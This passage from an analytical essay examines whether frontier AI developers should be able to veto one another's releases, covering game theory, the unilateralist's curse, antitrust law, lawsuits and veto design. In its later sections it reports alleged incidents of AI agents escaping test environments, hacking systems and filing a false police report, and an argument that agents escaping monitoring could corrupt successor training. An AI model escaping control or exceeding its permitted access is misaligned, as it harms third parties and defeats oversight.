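The example so far assumes that A is always the faster company. If B expects to overtake A, it has future releases to protect. Suppose one company releases two models per period and the other releases one, and they swap places every period. B's threshold then falls from an impossible 1.2 to 0.6, the same as with equal rates. If each lead lasts three periods, the threshold is about 0.74 when B has just fallen behind. A slower company can therefore have good reason to refrain from blocking its rival, as long as it believes it will regain the lead.

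Fear of retaliation no longer prevents blocking when one developer can win the race for good. If developer A's next model would put it permanently ahead of developer B, perhaps by automating A's research, B has no future releases worth protecting and will block the model whatever A threatens. Restraint can also fail well before the decisive release. If both developers know which period will be the last, both will block in that period because neither can retaliate afterward. Neither then has anything to lose by blocking in the period before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first period.

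Developers with a strong concern for safety would not necessarily refrain from blocking each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-take-all race to artificial general intelligence. In this model, if a developer trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's, a greater fear of catastrophe makes it move sooner. With a veto, such a developer could block its rival instead of racing it, which would be less dangerous. But the rival might well see the block as an attempt to win, and could have the same doubts about the blocker's safeguards.

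### The unilateralist's curse

The repeated game treats a block as a commercial act, so it leaves out the best argument for a veto. Even companies that care only about the common good will sometimes misjudge a model, and without a veto, one company's misjudgment is enough for it to be released.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen think it unwise, but the most optimistic one goes ahead, and the result affects everyone. The more countries that can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one overestimates the benefits, even though none of them is selfish or biased. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies would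 face the same curse even if they were purely altruistic.

If each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If six developers each have a dangerous model ready and a 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

A veto addresses this problem because a dangerous model is released only if all six developers mistakenly approve it. If each has a 10% chance of making that mistake and their errors are independent, the chance that all six do is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

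But the errors would hardly be independent. The developers hire from one another and may well rely on similar tests, so a danger that one of them misses could escape the others too. If their errors are identical, six approvals are no safer than one, and a dangerous model passes 10% of the time. Even a small overlap greatly raises the chance of approval. Suppose that for one dangerous model in ten, the developers either all see the danger or all miss it, and that their errors are otherwise independent. The chance of approval is then about 1%, or 10,000 times higher than with fully independent errors.

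*When Consensus Acquits* makes a similar point about courts. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges voted to convict. The paper defends this rule by arguing that, when someone may have captured the judges, a unanimous vote is the least trustworthy kind.

Developers may also lean towards approval as a group. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when only those able to take an action vote on it, the vote can exclude people who never acquired the means because they thought the action was a bad idea. A company that chose not to build frontier models because it considered them too dangerous would have no vote in a body of frontier developers.

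Others doubt that the curse is as serious as it sounds. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it afflicts people who ignore their own fallibility, since people who take their fallibility into account will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues accept this for ideal reasoners but doubt that humans can do the calculation. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the original paper that much recognised progress came from dissenters whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

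The case against a developer acting alone is stronger for AI releases than for most inventions, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. This supports some collective check, but a veto for every rival is only one kind.

### What unanimity costs

A veto lets the most pessimistic member block something good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the problem of unilateral action "with merely the sign reversed". Their example is the Security Council, where they acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interests while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

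Suppose a developer has correctly judged its model safe, but each of five rivals has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking it. The release has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going ahead, because any one rival can block it. For safe releases to pass 90% of the time, each rival could wrongly block only about 2% of them.

The table compares a veto with two other rules, using an illustrative 10% error rate throughout. In the last column, the maker has correctly judged its model safe.

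| Who must approve | Dangerous model passes, independent errors | Dangerous model passes, identical errors | Safe model passes, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker alone | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| The maker and at least three of five rivals | 0.09% | 10% | 99% |
| The maker and all five rivals | 0.0001% | 10% | 59% |

If developers' errors are independent, the majority rule gives most of the veto's protection and stops very few safe models. Bostrom and colleagues also found that majority voting did well in their simulations with five people. The veto's extra protection would be worth having if a dangerous release could be catastrophic and the developers' errors were independent. But their errors probably overlap, which would remove much of that protection.

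These figures are for rivals that block a model only when they judge it unsafe. If each rival also has a separate 10% chance of blocking a safe model for commercial reasons, the chance that a given rival lets it through falls to 81%, and the chance that all five do falls to 35%.

### Approving against one's own evidence

The arithmetic also assumes that every developer votes according to its own tests, but a unanimity rule may give it a reason not to. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that requiring a jury to be unanimous to convict can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, even though the rule seems certain to protect the innocent. Under this rule, a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

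When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty. A juror with some evidence of innocence can reason that, in that case, the other eleven have presumably seen evidence of guilt. The juror then votes guilty too. If several jurors reason this way, a defendant may be convicted even though many of them had doubts. But Feddersen told Kellogg Insight, in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that if jurors ignored what others might know, guilty people "would almost always be acquitted" under unanimity.

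Approving a model corresponds to a guilty verdict here. Suppose half of all proposed models are dangerous and all six developers must approve a release. Each developer has a test that is right 90% of the time, and the test run by one of them, B, shows a danger. B's veto changes the outcome only if the other five approve. If they are following their own tests, then five tests found the model safe and only B's found a danger, so the odds are 6,561 to 1 that the model is safe. B may therefore approve, even if it considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

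The other developers can reason the same way, so their approvals are weaker evidence of safety than they first appear to B. Under these assumptions, in equilibrium a developer with an alarming result approves about 15% of the time. About one in 6,000 dangerous models then passes, instead of one in a million, and the veto still blocks about 41% of safe models.

Laboratory tests partly support the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six people and found that, under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions did not all match the theory's predictions. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends the unanimity rule using a model that allows for mistrials and for communication among jurors before they vote.

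Developers could share their test results before voting too. That would help most if they wanted the same outcome, as the jurors in these models broadly do. But a company that wants to block a competitor has reason to exaggerate an alarming result. An honest doubter might approve an AI model because five others think it safe, but their judgment wouldn't sway this company.

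## Would a veto among competitors be a safety measure or a cartel?

A veto among competitors could be both a safety measure and a cartel. A release veto is an agreement that lets one company keep a competitor's product off the market, and US antitrust law is hostile to such agreements even when the companies mean well. Four subscribers have already sued the leading developers over a much looser understanding to slow down. A veto over rules inside a standards body would be easier to defend. Congress could make a veto lawful, but a handful of companies would still decide for people who had no say.

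### Agreements to restrict output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 without violating it, because a company that decides alone to hold back a product has made no agreement with its competitors.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. But some agreements are illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and that output includes the development and availability of products. If three cement makers each agree to shut a kiln, they cannot defend the agreement by showing that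 it made the air cleaner.

In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams must agree on some things, such as a schedule, to have any games to sell. The Court still struck the limits down. AI developers would find it harder to argue that they need one another's consent to have a product, since they have released models without it for years.

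A veto might not be lawful under the rule of reason either. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court refused to make an exception for dangerous products because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, in safety as well as in price.

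Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the argument for treating AI differently has to rest on the size of the danger.

### The legal risk of a release veto

Developers that joined a body with release vetoes would be agreeing that any member could block another's product. A plaintiff could easily prove that agreement, and proving an agreement is often the hardest part of a section 1 case.

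Felstead compared the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. He sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement to pause might be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold up another company's models. A release veto would probably be riskier than any of these, because the trigger would be a competitor's decision instead of a failed test.

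He also points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, also help to prove an illegal agreement. The same would be true of a veto. Safety advocates would want the body to record who blocked which model and why, and a plaintiff's lawyers would seek that record as evidence.

Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses. Suppose B blocks A's model for six months, and a jury finds that this cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month each. They lost $300 million, so the damages come to $900 million. Each company in an illegal agreement is liable for the whole amount, so even a member that wanted the release might have to pay. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges over agreements that are illegal per se.

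The members' best defence might be that a veto improves the product. A hospital may be more willing to buy a model if the developer's rivals have examined it and found nothing to object to. A court could count that as a benefit to competition. But a seal of approval would reassure the hospital just as well without keeping unapproved models off the market.

### The legal risk of a rule veto

Courts generally apply the rule of reason to groups that set technical standards, because common standards often help buyers and new companies. A 2004 law confirms this for standards organisations that are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals, but it does not protect the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not meet those conditions if its three founders kept control of it.

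Vetoing a rule change often restricts nobody, because the old rule stays in force. But if the standard binds all members and developer C blocks a change that would have let A's new model pass, C's veto keeps a competitor's product off the market, much as a release veto would. A court would then want to know why C objected. The steel companies that delayed plastic conduit lost in the Supreme Court in 1988, even though a private association had taken the vote.

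Competitors can also use a common standard to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the American carmakers settled a Justice Department lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay exhaust-pollution controls. A rule veto that kept a weak AI test in place would not be such a conspiracy if each developer could still test its own models more strictly. It would come close to one if the members also agreed not to go beyond the common test.

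### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can still defend such an agreement if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; give consumers a fair share of the benefit; restrict competition no more than necessary; and leave substantial competition in the market.

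These conditions leave more room for an argument about safety than the Professional Engineers decision does. A release veto would probably still fail the necessity test, since an independent evaluator could check a model without giving competitors control over its release. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission had never before treated an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel.

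### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four subscribers filed the first lawsuit over the call for a slowdown. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that slower improvement gives subscribers less for their money.

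Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani reports.

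Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, and the day after that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan says the complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

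The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement, because courts do not infer one from similar behaviour alone, and praising a rival's essay is not a promise to delay a product. They would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the essay and the delays Anthropic announced in November were its own. A signed charter with release vetoes would prove an agreement, and a blocked model would help show a loss.

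There appear to be no public reports of a ruling in the case as of early December 2026.

### The request for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

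Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits. The two requests are less contradictory than he implied, because a company that expects no law for several years might reasonably want permission to coordinate in the meantime. But a company that mainly wanted to hold back its rivals would make the same two requests.

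Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some US senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to defence legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for companies that powerful, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

The White House had also praised the rivalry that a veto would restrain. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, one of its economic officials, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and to see their models overtake one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But officials in the same administration told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to work out standards among themselves.

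### Existing law, guidance or an exemption

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked a group of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers are a better guide to the arguments than to opinion across the profession.

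Some experts thought existing antitrust law was enough. One argued that Congress should not clutter the law with special exceptions, although without them companies might avoid some useful cooperation for fear of being sued. The same expert thought a standards organisation could work within the present rules. Another opposed an exemption because the major developers had shown that their incentives do not protect the public, and wanted models to be regulated before release instead.

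The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption, but the antitrust agencies should explain what they would allow. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert who favoured such letters warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought guidance would be easier than a statute to correct as the technology changed. But the same expert considered it dangerous to let officials weigh lost competition against other social benefits, which the Professional Engineers decision may forbid anyway.

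Hardly any of the experts wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

The case for legislation is stronger for a pause than for most safety work, because existing protections do not cover pauses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it does not cover agreements that restrict output (Felstead, 2026). In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

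Felstead also suggests an exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, based on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. That could help developers warn one another, but it would not let them block a release.

| Option | Effect on a release veto | Remaining legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Members defend the veto in court | Per se illegality and triple damages |
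| Agency guidelines | Regulators say when they would apply the rule of reason | Courts, customers and states can disagree |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge the plan | Customers and states can still sue |
| Amended joint-research law | Could guarantee the rule of reason and limit damages | A court can still find the veto illegal |
| Exemption | Removes antitrust liability within its terms | Conduct outside those terms |
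| Binding government rule | A legal duty replaces the companies' agreement | Challenges to the rule itself |

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. By the time of Felstead's June article, they had opened a public inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines would help most with joint testing and incident reports, where the main obstacle may be caution among companies' lawyers. They would help less with a release veto, because a customer could sue regardless of the agencies' view.

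### What government supervision would change

If a statute required developers to stop work at specified thresholds, compliance would not be a conspiracy, and in Felstead's view most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He considers such a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Informal approval from officials gives much less protection. In 1940 a group of oil companies argued that federal employees had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for approving such plans and the companies had not used it. Developers that agreed on limits because a White House official encouraged them would be in a similar position.

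Official status isn't always enough either. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but practising dentists controlled it, and it ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board could be sued under antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it. That case concerned state governments, but the danger is the same when AI developers on a federal body rule on a rival's product.

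Congress might not be able to give competitors the final decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest. It objected that the law gave power to private persons whose interests were often adverse to those of others in the same business. Four years later the Court upheld a revised system in which coal producers could propose prices but a federal commission decided.

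A lawful system for AI would probably have to follow the second coal law. A rival could object to a release, but a public official would examine the objection and decide. The rival would no longer have a veto in Lijphart's sense, because a minority that can only ask a higher authority for protection cannot block a decision itself.

### Leaders and everyone else

An exemption would protect the members of a developers' body from lawsuits, but it would not show that they were the right people to decide. Critics of power-sharing have long made a similar complaint about its leaders, and Lijphart himself called them an "elite cartel" in his definition. The unwritten rules he found in the Netherlands included summit diplomacy, in which the top leaders settled the most sensitive questions, and secrecy, because leaders find it harder to make concessions when their followers are watching.

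The political scientist Paul Brass argued in 1991 that consociation inevitably violates the rights of some groups and some individuals. Bosnia's constitution, for example, reserves the presidency and the upper house of parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. The Alliance Party's loss of voting power at Stormont is a milder version of the same problem.

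Defenders of power-sharing can reply that voters choose the leaders and can replace them. In the Netherlands, the new party D66 campaigned against the old political system and won seven seats at its first election in 1967. Voters don't choose the leaders of AI companies. Customers can move to another developer, but an AI agent could steal the medical records of someone who isn't a customer of any of them.

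Secrecy would also be hard to avoid, because rivals would have to judge a model from test results that might help criminals or reveal trade secrets. Dutch voters could at least read the laws negotiated in private. Under a developers' veto, the public might learn only that a model had been delayed, and not whether rivals considered it dangerous or feared it would outcompete their own.

### Who should set the pace?

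Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. In his view, every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which could revise the plan once it became inconvenient. He thinks letting an industry shape its own regulation is a mistake, even if its leaders mean well.

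Much of Karpf's criticism concerns the outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

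Rival developers would be harder to capture in this way. They can pay for good engineers, and they have a commercial reason to look for faults in a competitor's model. But rivals who deal with one another repeatedly might also trade favours by letting each other's risky models through. Lijphart would count that as the restraint he hoped for, although to people outside the companies it would look very much like a captured regulator.

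David Sacks also distrusted Anthropic's motives. In October 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was objecting to state regulation, almost a year before Amodei's essay on pacing. Karpf shares Sacks's concern about capture but disagrees about the remedy, since he wants the government to enforce the law more aggressively.

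In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" but do not reject safety talks between companies. They discuss how to structure such talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the Buist plaintiffs, went further, telling the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

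The developers can fairly reply that they know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, and may see a danger months before a regulator has the staff to test for it. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no laboratory paused.

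This is a good argument for listening to rivals but a weaker one for letting them decide, because an official can use a rival's test results without giving the rival a vote. If no official body is ready in time, though, the choice may be between a flawed check by competitors and no check at all, and some people would reasonably prefer the flawed check. But antitrust lawsuits could delay such a check, which would reduce its advantage over legislation.

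### The costs to people without a vote

If rivals wrongly block a safe model, its maker loses sales and the blockers may gain them. Users also lose. Subscribers wait longer for a better tool or keep paying more for a worse one, and a doctor gets a model that could have helped with a diagnosis six months late. These users would have no say in the decision, and most would never know which model they had missed.

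The effect on smaller companies would vary. A start-up that builds products on A's models would have to wait along with A. A small developer trying to catch up might welcome the delay, unless it also needed the members' approval for its own first frontier model. Critics of a moat have most reason to fear this last case, because the established companies could keep the developer out by objecting every time, and it could not veto their releases in return.

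If rivals wrongly approve a dangerous model, it can harm outsiders. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI allegedly took days to discover. It also alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

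Even an honest release veto would not have stopped the July attack, because the agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environments, not from a released product.

The plaintiffs in the two lawsuits want nearly opposite things. The Buist plaintiffs want the companies to stop coordinating a slowdown, while the advocacy groups want a court to restrain the companies because their models have escaped control. Four companies, or their affiliates, are defendants in both. The same person could have an interest in both suits, as a subscriber who wants a better model and as a patient whose records an agent might reach.

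Competing developers would bear some of these costs through lost customers, damaged reputations and lawsuits. But a company can profit from blocking a rival's safe model, and it suffers only part of the harm if it approves a dangerous one.

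## How could a release veto be designed to limit deadlock?

No published rules for a veto among AI developers appear to exist, but recent plans for AI regulators address many of the same questions, such as which companies to cover and how fast someone must decide. Those plans and the record of other vetoes suggest a design in which rivals can delay a release for a few weeks and an outside panel decides whether it should wait longer. This would prevent indefinite deadlock, but two rivals acting in bad faith could delay a model for as long as two honest rivals could, and its developer could keep using it internally.

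### Members and triggers

Most plans define a frontier developer by computing power, money or both. Anthropic's June framework (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

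Each added member makes a mistaken block more likely. If any one rival can block a release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, a six-member body would let 59% of safe models through. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and a body of all twelve would let only 31% through.

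A small membership also has a drawback. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared that rules shaped by a handful of dominant firms would entrench those firms' closed models. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a compulsory industry body under government supervision. He would include start-ups that build frontier models, so that someone represents their interests, but would make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them a vote. He would also have the supervisor set the entry threshold, because established companies could set it to suit themselves.

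The body also has to decide which releases need review. If it reviewed only new models, a developer could add a dangerous ability in a later update, but reviewing every update would delay minor fixes. Anthropic suggests a workable test, which it proposed for deciding when a company must publish a safety report. A model meets the test if it is materially more capable in a listed area of risk than the company's earlier models, or if its safeguards are materially weaker than those of a comparable earlier model. Vague terms would cause disputes. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly covers "state-of-the-art" models that present national security risks, but Fortune's source said the framework did not clearly define either term.

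### Grounds for objecting

Anthropic's framework concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Developers already test for much of this. When METR first studied developers' safety policies, in 2024, it found that every policy it examined used capability thresholds for dangers of this kind.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill adds a severity threshold by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. A veto with that exclusion would require an objector to show what the model adds to the danger, not just that it is very capable.

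A short list of grounds for a veto will miss harms that nobody foresaw, as McCulloch's example of a disputed road in Northern Ireland shows, but an open-ended list lets a company describe lost customers as a danger to the public. A model's ability to automate research may be the easiest ground to misuse, because the model that most speeds up research is also the one most likely to put its maker ahead. A company that objects on this ground should have to name the further danger, such as a cyberattack that defenders could not yet stop.

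### How many members must object

Requiring two objections to block a release, instead of one, protects safe releases with a fairly small loss of safety, as long as the members make their mistakes independently. The table shows results for five rivals, each with a 10% chance of misjudging a model. The middle column adds a separate 10% chance that each rival objects for commercial reasons. The last column covers a dangerous model that its maker has misjudged and wants to release.

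| Objections needed | Safe model passes | Safe model passes, with commercial objections | Dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 35% | 0.001% |
| Two | 92% | 76% | 0.05% |
| Three | 99% | 95% | 0.9% |

Requiring a second objector would reduce deadlock less in practice, because a strong new model threatens every rival's sales. A company looking for a second objector might find one as easily as the DUP found a partner among the other unionist parties.

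Requiring more than one developer to object could prevent the only member that sees a real danger from blocking a release. If only one member has good tests for biological weapons, the others may not notice what it has found. Letting that member show the others its evidence before the deadline for objections would reduce this risk, though it would also help rivals coordinate a commercial objection. Nobody seems to have studied how many AI developers should have to object.

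### Delay or prohibition

An absolute veto would let rivals block a model's release permanently, so a suspensive veto, which only delays a release, looks safer. Belgium's alarm bell procedure works this way. Anthropic suggests a similar time limit for government restrictions. In an emergency, an agency could restrict a model before going to court, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

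A time limit helps less if the developer does not know what to fix. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an emergency order against a model would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger.

If objections expire automatically, a dangerous model may be released because the judges ran out of time. The body could let objections expire for models that run on the developer's own servers, but require explicit approval before anyone publishes weights, because published weights can't be recalled. Open-weight developers would see this, with some justification, as another rule that favours their closed competitors.

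### Who judges an objection

If the member companies judged objections, those that gain from a delay would decide whether it was justified. Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board of his proposed body. Each new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the existing independents. Developers could appeal a ruling to the board, then to the supervising agency and a federal court.

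Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board of his proposed watchdog, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. Companies would supply most of the computing power and technical staff. This would cost the public little, but engineers on loan would be judging their employers' rivals. Thomas would use loaned engineers only to help draft rules and full-time staff for everything else. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year.

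Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient reviewer. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Random assignment would also stop objectors from choosing a strict panel.

A panel that rules on objections to a release needs a reason to avoid both upholding weak objections and dismissing sound ones. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a licensed evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The bill does not list needless caution as a ground for revocation, so a panel working under the same rules would probably lean towards upholding objections.

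### The cost of a failed objection

Suppose A's new model would cost D $2 million a day in lost sales, and an objection delays it for 21 days. D saves $42 million even if the panel dismisses the objection. If the panel recognises bad faith only half the time, the fine has to exceed $84 million to deter D.

A fine that size for every failed objection would also deter honest members. A company with no money at stake that was 70% sure of its evidence would expect to lose about $25 million by objecting. The fine should therefore apply only to dishonest objections. The bill takes this approach to developers' public reports, punishing statements they know to be false but not reasonable ones made in good faith. However, it is hard to prove what a company knew, so a careful company could still object for commercial reasons at little risk.

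It would be simpler to suspend a member's right to object after two of its objections are dismissed. But that member could not then object to the next model, even if that model really was dangerous. No published proposal appears to address this point either.

### Internal use

A developer can still use a blocked model to write code and do research, which may be more dangerous than releasing it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported a debate inside both companies over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

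The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a company that cannot trust a model with the public should not trust it to build its successor. Agents that escape a company's monitoring could corrupt the next model's training data or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it. Patel also expects companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, legal work and product design, which slow research, and a company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models.

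A release veto would make public release more burdensome, so it could strengthen the incentive Patel describes. The veto might also do little to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period for internal research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout. A single six-week delay to the start of training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that rules on internal research matter more than when one stage begins.

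Several plans already cover internal use. Thomas would require models for internal use to pass safety tests, and the bill's emergency orders could restrict them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as releases. But safety researchers need access to a dangerous model to study it. If the body exempts safety work, a developer can relabel other research as safety work, and only people inside the company are likely to notice. Embedded evaluators could check for this if they had the access Amodei has promised them.

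Patel would go further and let developers use a model to build its successor only after the public has had it for at least 90 days. He did not propose this together with a veto. Combined with one, the rule would close the loophole, since a company whose release was on hold could not use the model for that research either. But it would also give rivals a much stronger reason to use the veto, because B could stop A's work on the next model too by blocking one product.

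### When a member leaves

In a voluntary body, a developer could resign as soon as its rivals blocked a model and then release it anyway. The charter could require six months' notice and keep existing blocks in force during that period, but this would work only if a court would enforce the agreement despite antitrust law. A long notice period would also discourage companies from joining. Thomas prevents such resignations by making membership compulsory, which requires an act of Congress.

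A company might also transfer a blocked model to someone else. An emergency order under the bill would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade the order. A veto body would need a similar rule for mergers and sales.

Departures also change the voting. If three of six members leave, each release has only two rivals to review it, so under a rule that requires two objectors, both must object to block the release.

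### Sharing evidence with a rival

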